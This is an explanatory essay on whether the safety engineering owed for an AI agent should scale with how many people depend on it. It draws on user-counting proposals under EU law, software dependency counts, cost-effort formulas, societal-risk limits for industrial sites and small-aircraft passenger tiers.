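# Scaling safety engineering rigor with the number of people who depend on an AI agent

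## The question and the ideas it rests on

Safety engineering is the practice of working out how a system could hurt people, then designing, testing and running it so that it rarely does. No one has the resources to do all of this work for every system, so regulators, standards bodies and companies sort systems into classes and require more work for the higher ones. They often sort the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by capability, with stricter duties once a model passes a certain threshold, such as those that leading AI laboratories have set for themselves. A different or additional rule would make the duties stricter as more people come to depend on the system.

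Suppose two AI agents run on the same model. One sorts a single person's email, and the other schedules appointments for the hospitals of a region with 600,000 residents. The model occasionally reads dates in the wrong order, so it takes a British clerk's "4/3" to mean April 3 instead of March 4. The email user misses a dinner or pays a bill late. In the hospitals, the same error could give a few thousand patients the wrong day, leave operating rooms empty and delay someone's cancer scan by thirty days. A rule based on capability still puts both agents in the same class because the test applies to the model, which they share.

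Should the number of people who depend on an agent change how much safety work its operator owes them? The required work could be set by the agent's capability, the number of people, or both. The choice seems easy for these two agents, since hardly anyone would want the hospital agent to get only the care that suits an email sorter. It is harder if a lone researcher runs the strongest model in existence, on which nobody else relies, while a hospital region books its appointments with an old and weak one. A rule based on capability would give the researcher strict duties and the region light ones, and a rule based on the number of people would do the reverse. A rule that uses both measures would also have to specify whether strict duties apply when either is high or only when both are. If both must be high, neither the researcher nor the region would face strict duties.

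### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or an email account. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) contrast agents with chatbots, which answer what a person asks, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. A person gives an agent a multi-step task, and the agent inspects files, runs commands and creates or changes documents by itself.

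An AI agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. The hospital agent looks up free slots, picks one, writes the booking, checks that the booking went through and sends the patient a message. If it gets a date wrong, the error is already in the calendar, and perhaps on the patient's phone, whereas a chatbot's error stays on the screen until somebody acts on it.

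What an agent can do depends on its tools as much as on its model. An agent with permission to edit a surgical calendar can cancel an operation, but an agent running the same model with read-only access cannot, however capable the model is. A careful rule about capability would therefore have to cover permissions as well as test scores, and it would still not reflect the number of patients in the calendar.

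### Rigor and tiers

Rigor is the amount and strictness of the work people do to prevent, detect and contain failures, together with the evidence that this work succeeded. It usually begins with hazard analysis. Engineers describe the system and its job, list what could go wrong, and trace each item to the harm it could cause, noting its severity and likelihood. For the hospital agent's trouble with dates, the analysis suggests several safeguards. The operator can require every date to reach the agent with the month spelled out, which removes the source of the error. It can ask patients to confirm each new time by text message, which catches the error before anyone travels. It can also keep last night's schedule ready to restore, which limits the damage if an error gets through.

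Testing means running the agent on, say, a year of old bookings and some awkward cases invented by a tester before giving it access to a live calendar. In a review, someone who did not build the agent reads the analysis and test results and can refuse approval. Isolation limits how far a failure can spread. For example, the agent may be able to move an appointment but not delete a patient's record, and each hospital may run its own copy so that a corrupted calendar in one does not affect the others. Monitoring continues after launch, for instance with an alarm that sounds when cancellations per hour reach five times the usual number. Incident response covers what happens after the alarm, including who can switch the agent off at three in the morning, how staff book by hand in the meantime, and who tells the patients.

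An operator can do each of these things lightly or thoroughly. For one mailbox, an afternoon of testing and an undo button may be enough. For a hospital region, the operator might hire outside reviewers, rehearse the shutdown and put the whole argument for the agent's safety in writing. British law already requires something like that written argument in dangerous industries. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE (the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace safety) describes a trend toward "safety cases" wherever a hazard could have severe consequences. In a safety case, the firm responsible writes down its protective measures and submits them to the regulator. HSE also lists proportionality, meaning action "commensurate to the risks", among the principles of good regulation, partly because any workplace contains a great many hazards and a duty to address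 them all formally would be an "excessive and largely useless burden". HSE still presents the document as the approach its inspectors use to evaluate risks.

A tier is a class that a rule assigns a system to, and it determines which duties apply. For example, DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software with no effect on safety. Developers must complete more tasks and produce more documents at the upper levels. Tiers make duties predictable, but they are somewhat crude because danger rises gradually while duties jump at a boundary. The choice of which quantity to base the boundary on therefore matters a great deal.

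### Three inputs to a tier

A rule can draw that boundary by what the system can do, what people use it for, or how many people rely on it. In practice the three often rise together, so separating them takes some care.

HSE distinguishes a hazard, which is the potential for harm in a thing's properties, from a risk, which is the chance that the hazard will hurt someone in some specified way. A drum of solvent is equally flammable in an empty field and in a school basement, but the risk is much greater in the school. An AI agent's capability is mostly part of the hazard, because the agent has it wherever it runs. How the agent is used and how many people depend on it describe the circumstances in which people are exposed to the hazard, and HSE holds that it makes sense to consider those circumstances in most cases.

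That counts against a tier based on capability alone, but it isn't conclusive, because some abilities endanger people who never relied on the system. A model that could help a single user build a biological weapon would threaten millions of strangers, but a count of the people who depend on it would include only that user.

How a system is used is the input that people most easily confuse with how many people depend on it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compare a failure at a bank with one at a utility. When an AI model fails at the bank, a customer may get an unneeded fraud alert. When an AI-enabled control system fails at the utility, the power or water may go out. The difference lies in what the AI is doing and how much people need it, not in scale, since a large bank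 can easily have more customers than a town's waterworks. Rules that sort by use, as the EU AI Act does for many systems, would separate the bank from the waterworks regardless of how many customers each has.

The number of people relying on an agent can also grow from one to a million without any change to the software or any single decision that a reviewer could examine. A tier that was right at launch may therefore be wrong a year later. The other inputs change through specific decisions, such as giving the agent a new model or new tools, or putting it to a new use.

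### Breadth and depth of dependence

A dependent is anyone an agent would harm by acting wrongly, stopping or changing, whether or not that person uses it directly. The hospital agent's dependents include patients who have never heard of it. Personal agents also have dependents who don't use them, though on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes personal assistants called dots. In one example, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps the organizer rearrange the shifts. The organizer is the user, but the volunteers are also dependents because they may turn up at the wrong hour if the dot makes a mistake.

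The definition includes stopping because an agent can cause harm when it stops working. If the email sorter goes down, its owner sorts the mail by hand for a week. But if the hospital agent goes down and the region has kept no booking staff, patients cannot get appointments, even though the agent made no mistake.

Breadth of dependence is the number of people who depend on an agent, and depth of dependence is how badly a failure would harm one of them, given the alternatives at hand. For example, one agent might control the ventilators of ten patients while another suggests recipes to a million people. A fault in the ventilator agent could kill a patient within minutes unless a nurse is close by with a hand pump. Most faults in the recipe agent would spoil a dinner, and the cook could use a cookbook instead. The recipe agent has a hundred thousand times as many dependents, but nobody would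 give it the more rigorous engineering, so a rule based only on breadth would get this case wrong.

But the recipe assistant can also cause serious harm. Some of its million users will have a severe nut allergy, and some will preserve food at home, where a bad instruction can cause botulism. If one user in 100,000 lands in the hospital after following its advice, that is ten people, as many as are on the ventilators. Rare but severe harms have more chances to occur when an agent has many users, and an average over all users would hide them.

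Depth can also grow while breadth stays the same. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labor gradually, which leaves fewer chances for people to step in while something is going wrong. If a hospital region lets its booking clerks go, the same number of people depend on its AI agent, but each has more to lose from an outage.

### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that a given person comes to harm in a given period. Societal risk is the chance that a single event harms many people at once. Two systems can have the same individual risk but very different societal risk.

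In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of missing an urgent treatment because of a scheduling fault. Each patient could have a separate agent that fails independently of the others, or all 1,000 could rely on one agent whose failure makes them all miss treatment at once.

| | 1,000 separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
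| Average number harmed per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no harm at all | about 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance per year that one event harms all 1,000 | none | 1 in 1,000 |

A patient who cares only about their own risk has no reason to prefer either arrangement, but the two are very different for the hospitals. With separate agents, the probability that ten or more patients miss treatment in a year is about one in nine million. The shared agent runs for centuries, on average, without a failure, but when it fails, 1,000 urgent cases need a new slot on the same day. If the shared agent grows to serve a million patients, each patient's risk is still one in 1,000 and the chance of a failure in any year is the same, but the failure is a thousand times bigger. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would see no reason to require more rigorous safety engineering.

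HSE weighs both. It treats societal risk as one kind of "societal concern", a wider group that covers hazards that could provoke a social and political response if they materialized, such as nuclear power and railway travel. Part of its reasoning is that a large accident can destroy public trust in the operator, the regulator and the government, even where the existing precautions were very good. HSE applies the term societal risk to events that kill several people. For AI agents, the term is more useful if it also covers other serious harm, since a scheduling failure will cause far more delayed treatments than deaths. HSE describes the question of how much extra money and effort the large event deserves as "intensely political".

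The agents in the example are also more independent of each other than most real ones. A thousand personal agents that run on one company's model share that model's faults, and an update that breaks one may break them all at the same time. The email sorter from the opening has only one person depending on it if we ignore the other copies.

### Why the question is live in 2026

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users as of late September in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Most of them chat with the model rather than delegate work to it. OpenAI's products for delegated work, ChatGPT Work and the coding and office agent Codex, had more than 35 million weekly users at that point, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Johnston and colleagues, all of whom worked for OpenAI as staff or contractors, found that the number of active Codex users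 rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share of active users at organizations outside OpenAI who used Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to around 17% by June 2026. Among consumers the share was below 1%. Customers and colleagues tend to rely on the work that people at organizations produce, so more people probably depend on an agent through each user there than through a user at home. Axios also reports that ordinary people started letting Codex, Claude Code and the personal agent OpenClaw manage their calendars and control their browsers at the beginning of 2026.

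One product line now includes agents similar to the two in the opening. In *Introducing dots*, OpenAI announced always-on agents for individuals in September 2026, along with "specialist dots" for organizations. On December 2 it extended the personal agents to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. The figures above all count users, and a hospital region that adopted such an agent might add a few dozen.

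## Counting the people who depend on an agent

Users are the easiest people to count because they leave a record when they log in. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out how a regulator could count users. The EU AI Act ties the risk from a general-purpose model partly to the model's "reach", and Annex XIII of the Act lists registered users among the factors the Commission must consider. However, the researchers found no agreed definition of reach.

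One measure is the number of people who interact directly with a given model, meaning that they give it an input and it responds. This includes people who type a question into a chatbot, upload documents for analysis or call the model from their own code. It does not include people who read an article without knowing that a model wrote it, or people who receive an automated decision.

### From requests to users

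Under the proposal, every company that makes a model available would report how many users sent that model more than N requests within a period T. Röttger and colleagues suggest a month for T. They leave N open, but want it above one, so that a single try doesn't count, and low enough to include casual users. The company would count accounts where people have them and otherwise count IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, which is less exact because one person may use several.

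N is less useful for agents than for chatbots. An agent that checks a mailbox every ten minutes sends over 4,000 requests a month, even if its owner has forgotten it exists. Any reasonable way of calculating N would count that owner as an active user.

The count is also specific to a model version, because the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI apply to models, not to the products built on them. If a hospital region switched its booking agent to a new model, the agent's users would move from one model's total to another's even though the same patients would depend on the same agent, so a rule about dependence would have to count people by agent.

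Many users reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. If a company builds a travel app on a model and two million people use it through the company's single API account, the firm selling API access still sees one customer. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that API counts may fall far short of the number of users, so they would also have the travel company report how many people use its app. The regulator would then add up the reports for each model.

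The totals count some people twice, because someone may use the same model through two companies, or through one company's app and its API. They also include the travel company as an API customer, but one addition to its two million users is clearly negligible. Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect on the totals to be negligible too.

The proposal has two thresholds. The first determines which companies must report. It would probably be in the thousands of users, so hundreds of companies would report. The second determines when a model's total is large enough to matter for its classification, and the suggested level is millions of users. Both figures are rough guesses, because almost no public data exist on how many people use each model. Under the proposal, reporting would start several months before the exact thresholds are set.

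The reporting threshold would still leave some API users hidden. Suppose the regulator sets it at 2,000 users, and 1,000 small firms each run an app with 1,500 users on the same model. None of the firms would have to report, so the total would count their 1.5 million users as 1,000 API customers. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large companies to serve most users, in which case the total would miss few people. Agent use may be less concentrated, because a firm can set up agents for its own staff and customers.

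Röttger and colleagues reject public measures of popularity, such as a model's downloads, its mentions in the news or its "stars" (bookmarks that developers give a project on the code-sharing site GitHub), even though using them would spare companies the reporting. They do so because none of these measures shows how many people used a given model in a given month, or how many of them were in the EU. A downloaded model may be used by nobody or by a whole hospital, and a closed model has no downloads. Some of the measures can also be manipulated. Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, cite a price of €0.08 per star and point to a ready-made tool for inflating download counts.

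Röttger and colleagues reject surveys too. People often don't know which model they are using, let alone which version, and a regulator would have to survey a large, representative sample every month or so.

### The people outside the definition

Röttger and colleagues leave out people whom a model affects indirectly because including them would make reach "effectively infinite". Every internet user could then count as within reach of every major model, so reach could not sort those models into tiers. Their definition also suits the harm they have in mind, a biased chatbot gradually shifting the opinions of the people who talk to it.

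An agent can harm people who have never used it directly. The hospital agent's region has 600,000 residents, but the definition would count a few dozen booking staff and no patients, so the region wouldn't have to report.

The worry that the count would be infinite is convincing for exposure but less so for dependence. Most people online have seen an AI-generated picture in an advertisement, but few would be harmed if the image generator stopped working. Counting only the people who would be harmed keeps the list finite. This takes more work than counting accounts, because the operator has to judge who would be harmed instead of reading a number from a log.

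EU law already has a limited way of counting people beyond a service's direct users. The Digital Services Act puts stricter duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly "active recipients" in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), a platform must count sellers, advertisers and everyone who sees content on its pages, including people who scroll past without logging in or buying anything. The count covers only people who encounter the platform's own interface, so it excludes someone who hears about a product from a friend. Companies should avoid counting a person twice where possible, but the law neither requires nor permits them to track people for that purpose.

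The choice of definition can decide the tier. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers. Based on the value of the other sellers' sales, it argued that only about 30 million people counted, which is below the threshold of 45 million. But more than 83 million people used the site, and Zalando could not tell which of them had seen the other sellers' offers. The Court of Justice of the European Union reported that the EU's General Court therefore let the Commission count them all. A similar principle would suit agents, so that an operator who can't tell which customers its agent affects would have to count every customer.

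The DSA counts users more narrowly for search engines, including only people who submit a query and see results. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The relevant figure was 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) call these people only a slice of ChatGPT's EU users, since many conversations don't involve a web search.

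Röttger and colleagues also exclude people who host a model purely for their own use, because they would hardly affect a count in the millions and requiring them to report would be impractical. This is sensible for a chatbot, but an agent's only user may not be the only person who depends on it. A landlord who runs an agent on a home computer to sort repair requests may be its only user, while eighty tenants depend on it to get their repairs done.

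They also exclude critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance. They accept that a model used there may pose a systemic risk, but treat this as a separate sense of reach, based on where people use a model rather than how many use it. This exclusion leaves out many of the cases in which an agent has few users but many people depend on it.

### How software counts indirect dependents

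Programmers have counted indirect dependence for years, because most software is built from packages of code that other people wrote. If package A uses B and B uses C, then A depends on C, although A's author may never have heard of C. In March 2016, a small package called left-pad was removed from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. The removal broke a large share of the packages there because they used left-pad directly or through other packages.

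In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) measured this for the whole registry by counting all the packages that depend on each package, directly or indirectly. They called this count "package reach", although Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect links from their definition of reach. The most popular packages often had more than 100,000 dependents. The researchers could count them because every package lists the packages it uses in a public file. Patients and customers don't publish lists of the AI agents they depend on, so an agent's operator would have to work out from records who depends on it.

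Indirect counts can also be harder to fake. After a scheme began to reward the makers of widely used packages, people published junk packages on npm that listed one another as dependencies. Swierzy and colleagues found more than 70,000 of them. These packages made up 532 of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents, but none of the top 1,000 when indirect dependents were also counted. An operator facing stricter duties would instead want to make its count look small, as Zalando's argument illustrates.

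The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, combines dependents with other signs of importance. The Securing Critical Projects WG's *criticality score*, the work of one of its working groups, rates open-source projects on a scale meant to run from 0 (least critical) to 1 (most critical). The formula is

C = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ αᵢ · log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))

where Sᵢ is the project's value for input i, αᵢ is the weight of that input, and Tᵢ is a cap beyond which a higher value earns nothing more. The table works it through for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines.

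| Input | Weight | Cap | Kubernetes | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 87 | 0.934 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 3,999 | 1.948 |
| Contributors' organizations | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.747 |
| Code changes per week | 1 | 1,000 | 97.2 | 0.664 |
| Releases in the past year | 0.5 | 26 | 70 | 0.500 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 3,062 | 0.471 |
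| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,395 | 0.500 |
| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 5.5 | 0.675 |
| Dependents | 2 | 500,000 | 454,393 | 1.985 |
| Total | 8.5 | | | 8.424 |

Dividing 8.424 by 8.5 gives 0.991. (A worked example in the Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index*, which uses the score to select projects, adds the same weights up to 9.5 by mistake. Its sample project should score 0.94 instead of 0.84.)

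The logarithm makes the score rise slowly as the number of dependents grows. A project that goes from 40 dependents to 12,000 gains only about 0.10, if nothing else changes. Most of the other inputs measure how active a project is, so an important but inactive project can score low. A ten-year-old package with one author, no activity and no update for two years, on which 500,000 others depend, scores 0.33. That is a third of Kubernetes's score, although the package has more dependents and probably needs more attention.

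The figure for dependents is itself a proxy. The working group counts how often other projects mention the package in the notes programmers attach to code changes, a method it calls "hack-ish". OpenSSF (2022) also points out that the count can cover only open-source dependents, so it misses, for example, a bank that builds its payment system on the package but keeps its own code private.

### One agent, six counts

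Suppose the owner of a medical supply company sets up an agent to route orders to warehouses and pays for the underlying model through an API account. The owner and 40 colleagues message the agent. It routes orders for 12,000 customers, who use a web form and never deal with the agent directly.

| Method | Who counts | Count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF's count of dependents | nobody, since the agent is private | 0 |
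| API customers | the owner's account | 1 |
| Reach, as Röttger and colleagues define it | the owner and colleagues | 41 |
| API and interface reports added together | the same people, plus the API account | 42 |
| Exposure, on the DSA's model for platforms | also any customers who see what the agent writes | 41 to 12,041 |
| Direct and indirect dependents | the owner, colleagues and customers | 12,041 |

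The DSA doesn't apply to a company's internal agent, so that row only borrows its method. All 12,000 customers count if the agent writes the delivery date on each customer's order page, and none count if it writes nothing they can see. A small change to the product can also shift reach. If the company lets the agent answer customers' emails, those who write to it interact with it directly, and reach could rise from 41 to 12,041 even though nobody has become more dependent.

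A regulator using the proposal by Röttger and colleagues would see the agent only as one API customer in the report of the firm that sells access to the model, because the company itself has far too few users to report anything.

The last row isn't exact either. It leaves out the warehouse staff and anyone a customer orders for, such as the residents of a nursing home. It also depends on the period the count covers. If each customer orders once every three months, about 4,000 have an order in any given month, and a monthly count would come to roughly 4,041. A year seems the better period for measuring dependence, since a customer who orders in March will expect the agent's work to be done in June as well.

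Even a rough count of this kind is far more informative than 41. The company could produce it in an afternoon by listing the people whose orders the agent handled in the past year and removing duplicates. Counting the nursing home residents would take longer, but the company could ask its larger customers how many people they buy for.

### Depth, alternatives and time

Most of the 12,000 customers might buy bandages and gloves, while 60 need oxygen deliveries to breathe at home. The count treats them all equally, although a lost order would annoy most customers and one of the 60 may need an ambulance. An operator could report the 60 separately so that an average over all customers doesn't hide them.

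The harm a failure does also depends on substitutability, or what people can use instead. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) includes substitutability in an assessment of how much banks and other financial firms depend on outside AI services. The Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considers a service potentially less critical if firms can easily replace it. It suggests looking at the cost and time of switching, the number of competing providers, and how the main services compare in price and performance.

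Regulators have done little of this so far. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Many respondents tracked which AI services came from outside providers, but the Board found little evidence that they examined in depth how easily those services could be replaced.

The time to switch is probably the most informative of these measures. The medical supply company handles about 133 orders a day. If its staff can take over by hand within half a day, an outage delays about 67 orders. If the company has to install a replacement, which takes three weeks, the outage delays about 2,800. The number of dependents is 12,041 in both cases. Even a dozen rival products won't help a patient who needs oxygen tomorrow if installing one takes three weeks, and a backup agent that runs on the same model may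 stop at the same time.

Switching can also get harder over time. The Board expects that agents built to work with many of a firm's other tools could make the firm more reliant on the companies that develop those agents. It advises regularly reassessing how critical a service is, because the firm's use of it and the available substitutes change.

How long people have relied on an agent matters because they forget how to work without it. In the agent's first month, the 40 colleagues still know which warehouse stocks oxygen and whom to call when it runs out. Three years later, some of them have left and the phone list is out of date. A monthly count of users would show 41 people both times. The company could learn more by switching the agent off for a morning, with someone ready to restart it, and timing how long its staff take to send out the first oxygen order.

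## How much more care larger numbers justify

About 12,000 people depend on the medical supply company's agent. If 120,000 did, the company should work harder to prevent failures, but probably not ten times as hard, because fixing a bug once fixes it for every customer. A short calculation gives a rough idea of how much harder.

### The effort formula

Let r be the company's effort, in months of engineering work, and c the price of a month. N is the number of dependents, and L is the loss to each of them if the agent fails. Without any effort, the agent has a chance p0 of failing in a given year. Each month of work cuts that chance by the same proportion, so after r months it is p0·e^(−kr), where a larger k means more effective work. The total cost, counting both the work and a year's average harm, is

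cr + N·L·p0·e^(−kr)

Another month is worth paying for as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. The cost and the benefit are equal when c = kNLp0·e^(−kr), so the cheapest amount of effort is

r* = (1/k) · ln(kNLp0/c)

If this comes out negative, the best choice is zero.

The optimal effort therefore grows with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the number of dependents adds the same amount of work. At that level of effort, the expected total harm is c/k, which doesn't depend on N. As N grows, each dependent faces less risk because the same total harm is spread over more people.

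Suppose a month of work costs $15,000 and halves the failure rate. The agent starts with a 1% chance of failing each year, and a failure costs each person who depends on it $1,000.

| Dependents | Months of work | Cost of work | Chance of failure per year | Average loss per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | $0 | 1 in 100 | $10.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | $33,000 | 1 in 460 | $2.16 |
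| 100,000 | 5.5 | $83,000 | 1 in 4,600 | $0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.9 | $133,000 | 1 in 46,000 | $0.02 |

When fewer than about 2,160 people depend on the agent, extra safety work costs more than it saves. Above that number, the average harm is about $21,600 a year, whether the agent serves 10,000 people or a million.

These figures count only one year of harm. If the agent will do the same work for five years, each dependent could lose five times as much. Safety work is then justified from about 430 dependents, and the agents with larger numbers of dependents each justify another 2.3 months of it.

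The formula multiplies breadth by depth, N·L, so it can be used to compare the ventilator agent with the recipe agent. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the potential loss is $100 million for ten ventilator patients and $10 million for a million spoiled dinners at $10 each. With the same starting failure rate, the ventilator agent gets 5.5 months of work and the recipe agent gets 2.2.

The formula adds up everyone's costs, but the company pays for the engineer while its customers bear most of the losses. If the company expects to compensate them for only a tenth of what they lose, it will save money by doing nothing until more than 21,600 people depend on the agent. Beyond that, it will do 3.3 months less work than the formula recommends. This is a reason for regulators to set a minimum even for companies that calculate their own costs correctly.

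### If failures fall more slowly

The failure rate could plausibly halve each month if each month adds a new, independent safeguard. If patients catch half of the wrong dates in their text messages and a separate program catches half of the rest, only a quarter get through. Testing tends to be less productive, because showing that failures are ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials. With testing, the failure rate might fall only in proportion to 1/r.

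With a failure rate of a/r, the total cost is cr + NLa/r, and the cheapest effort is

r* = √(NLa/c)

Suppose the failure rate is 1% after one month of work, 0.5% after two and 0.1% after ten, with the other figures as before. Effort should now grow with the square root of N, the number of people who depend on the agent. The company should do 2.6 months of work if 10,000 people depend on it and 26 months if a million do. Each person's risk still falls as N grows, but the total harm rises from about $39,000 to $387,000 a year.

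The two curves give similar answers for 10,000 people, but for a million, one gives nine months of work and the other more than two years. An operator can get some idea of which curve applies by recording how many failures remain after each month of work. On either curve, effort should grow more slowly than the number of people who depend on the agent. This holds even if the failure rate falls as 1/r^a for some small a, since effort then grows as N^(1/(1+a)), and that exponent is always below one.

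### Shared failure

As in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, sharing one agent leaves the average harm unchanged but concentrates it in rare, large failures. If each of 10,000 people has a 0.001 chance per year of being harmed, the average is ten victims a year either way. But the standard deviation rises from about 3 with separate agents that fail independently, where most years bring between four and sixteen victims, to about 316 with one shared agent.

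Most real agents fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two agents and p is the chance that one fails, the standard deviation is

√(Np(1−p)(1 + (N−1)ρ))

With 10,000 agents, even a correlation of 0.01 between failures raises the standard deviation of the number of failures per year from 3 to 32. At that correlation, if one agent fails, any other agent's chance of failing in the same year rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

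Anthropic points out in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that all copies of a model generation have the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Their choices are therefore highly correlated, and "consistent mistakes compound". Anthropic doesn't quantify the correlation, which probably varies widely between kinds of mistake. Two copies will usually misread the same ambiguous date in the same way, but a mistake one copy makes because of a strange email may never occur in another.

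Aviation engineers are strict about failures that might share a cause. Under *AC 23.1309-1E*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on small airplanes, losing either the communication radio or the navigation receiver is not considered a hazard, because the pilot still has the other, but losing a power supply that feeds both is. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Means of Compliance with the Special Condition VTOL* (2021), which covers aircraft that take off vertically, counts any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent as a single failure, and it allows no single failure to be catastrophic. By that standard, 10,000 agents running on one model would count as one component until somebody showed that their failures were independent.

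A failure that affects many people at once can also make each person's loss worse. If ten patients lose their appointments, the hospital can fit them in on Friday, but 10,000 patients would compete for the same few openings. If the loss per person grows in proportion to the number of people affected, the total loss grows with N². Each doubling of N then adds two months of work in the effort formula instead of one, and the best failure rate falls in proportion to 1/N².

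### Limits on large accidents

Regulators of chemical plants have had to decide how much rarer a larger accident should be. They use a graph called an FN-curve, which shows how often accidents that kill N or more people are likely to happen. A limit line on the graph sets the highest acceptable frequency for each value of N.

HSE proposes one point on such a limit. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected more than once every 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where British ministers judged the risk from a cluster of industrial installations to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE applies it only to major industrial installations and warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Applying it to AI agents would require at least as much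 caution.

Under the Dutch rule for industrial sites, the yearly chance of an accident killing N or more people was not supposed to exceed 1/1,000 divided by N², for any N of ten or more. The table compares this limit with the British one. The British entry for 50 deaths is HSE's own, and the others are extended from it on the assumption that the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths.

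| Deaths in one accident | British figure, extended in proportion | Dutch rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 50 | once in 5,000 years | once in 2.5 million years |
| 100 | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 | once in 100,000 years | once in a billion years |

Under a proportional limit, a hundred accidents that each kill ten people are as bad as one that kills 1,000. The Dutch rule treats the single accident as a hundred times worse than the hundred smaller ones combined. One justification is that a large accident can overwhelm a town's hospitals and fire crews, just as 10,000 patients competing for the same appointments would overload a health service.

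Both countries have applied their figures less strictly than the table might suggest. According to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, by the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, the Dutch value was a guide, not a hard legal limit, and municipalities had some freedom in how they used it. In Britain, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major hazard sites, says that HSE's current policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, though operators should voluntarily take the measures that are reasonably cheap. When HSE judges whether a safety measure costs too much, it should still take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go", according to its *COMAH Safety Reports*.

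The Netherlands has since moved away from the curve. *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid* (Post, 2023) describes new rules, effective January 1, 2024, that keep a limit of one in a million per year on the risk of death at a given place. For group risk, the rules mark out areas around a site where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach people, and an authority can use a map of these areas without calculating the odds of a thousand deaths. The rules also put hospitals and nursery schools in a category of very vulnerable buildings.

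Dutch policy never treated large death tolls consistently. *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of the country's industrial and flood safety policies, notes that the cost-benefit analyses for flood defenses gave every death the same weight, while the industrial rule gave extra weight to large accidents. The study also argues that calls for uniform societal risk criteria confuse equity with efficiency.

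### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who design industrial control systems turn these limits into requirements for individual safeguards. The international standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below. When a plant needs an emergency shutdown, a SIL 1 system may fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100. At SIL 4, the range is one in 10,000 to one in 100,000.

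Suppose a chemical reactor overheats once every ten years and will explode unless an automatic shutdown works. If the plant's owner wants no more than one explosion in 5,000 years, the shutdown can fail at most once in 500 attempts, which is SIL 2. Then a housing estate is built next door, so an explosion could kill ten times as many people. If the owner tightens the target in proportion, to one explosion in 50,000 years, the shutdown can fail at most once in 5,000 attempts, which is SIL 3. Under a rule based on 1/N², the shutdown would have to reach SIL 4.

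The effort formula also implies one extra level for every tenfold increase in dependents, because the failure rate that minimizes total cost, c/(kNL), falls tenfold. It is difficult to show that an AI agent has reached the required level. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from years of maintenance records, but estimating a failure rate for complex software is much harder.

### Passenger seats

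Rules for small aircraft come close to setting rigor by the number of people at risk. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2020) divide small airplanes into four levels, for up to 1, 6, 9 and 19 passengers. Some requirements also depend on speed. If a slow level 3 airplane with more than one engine loses critical thrust, it must still be able to climb 1 foot for every 100 feet forward at 400 feet above the runway, while a level 4 airplane must be able to climb 2 feet. The manufacturer of a level 4 airplane must also calculate how much runway the pilot needs to abort a takeoff after a sudden loss of thrust, which isn't required for slow airplanes at the lower levels.

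The FAA used to divide small airplanes by weight and engine type. That worked while light airplanes were simple, but manufacturers began building fast, complex light ones. In *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), the FAA explains that it chose to divide them by number of passengers partly because that number "has historically correlated to risk tolerance".

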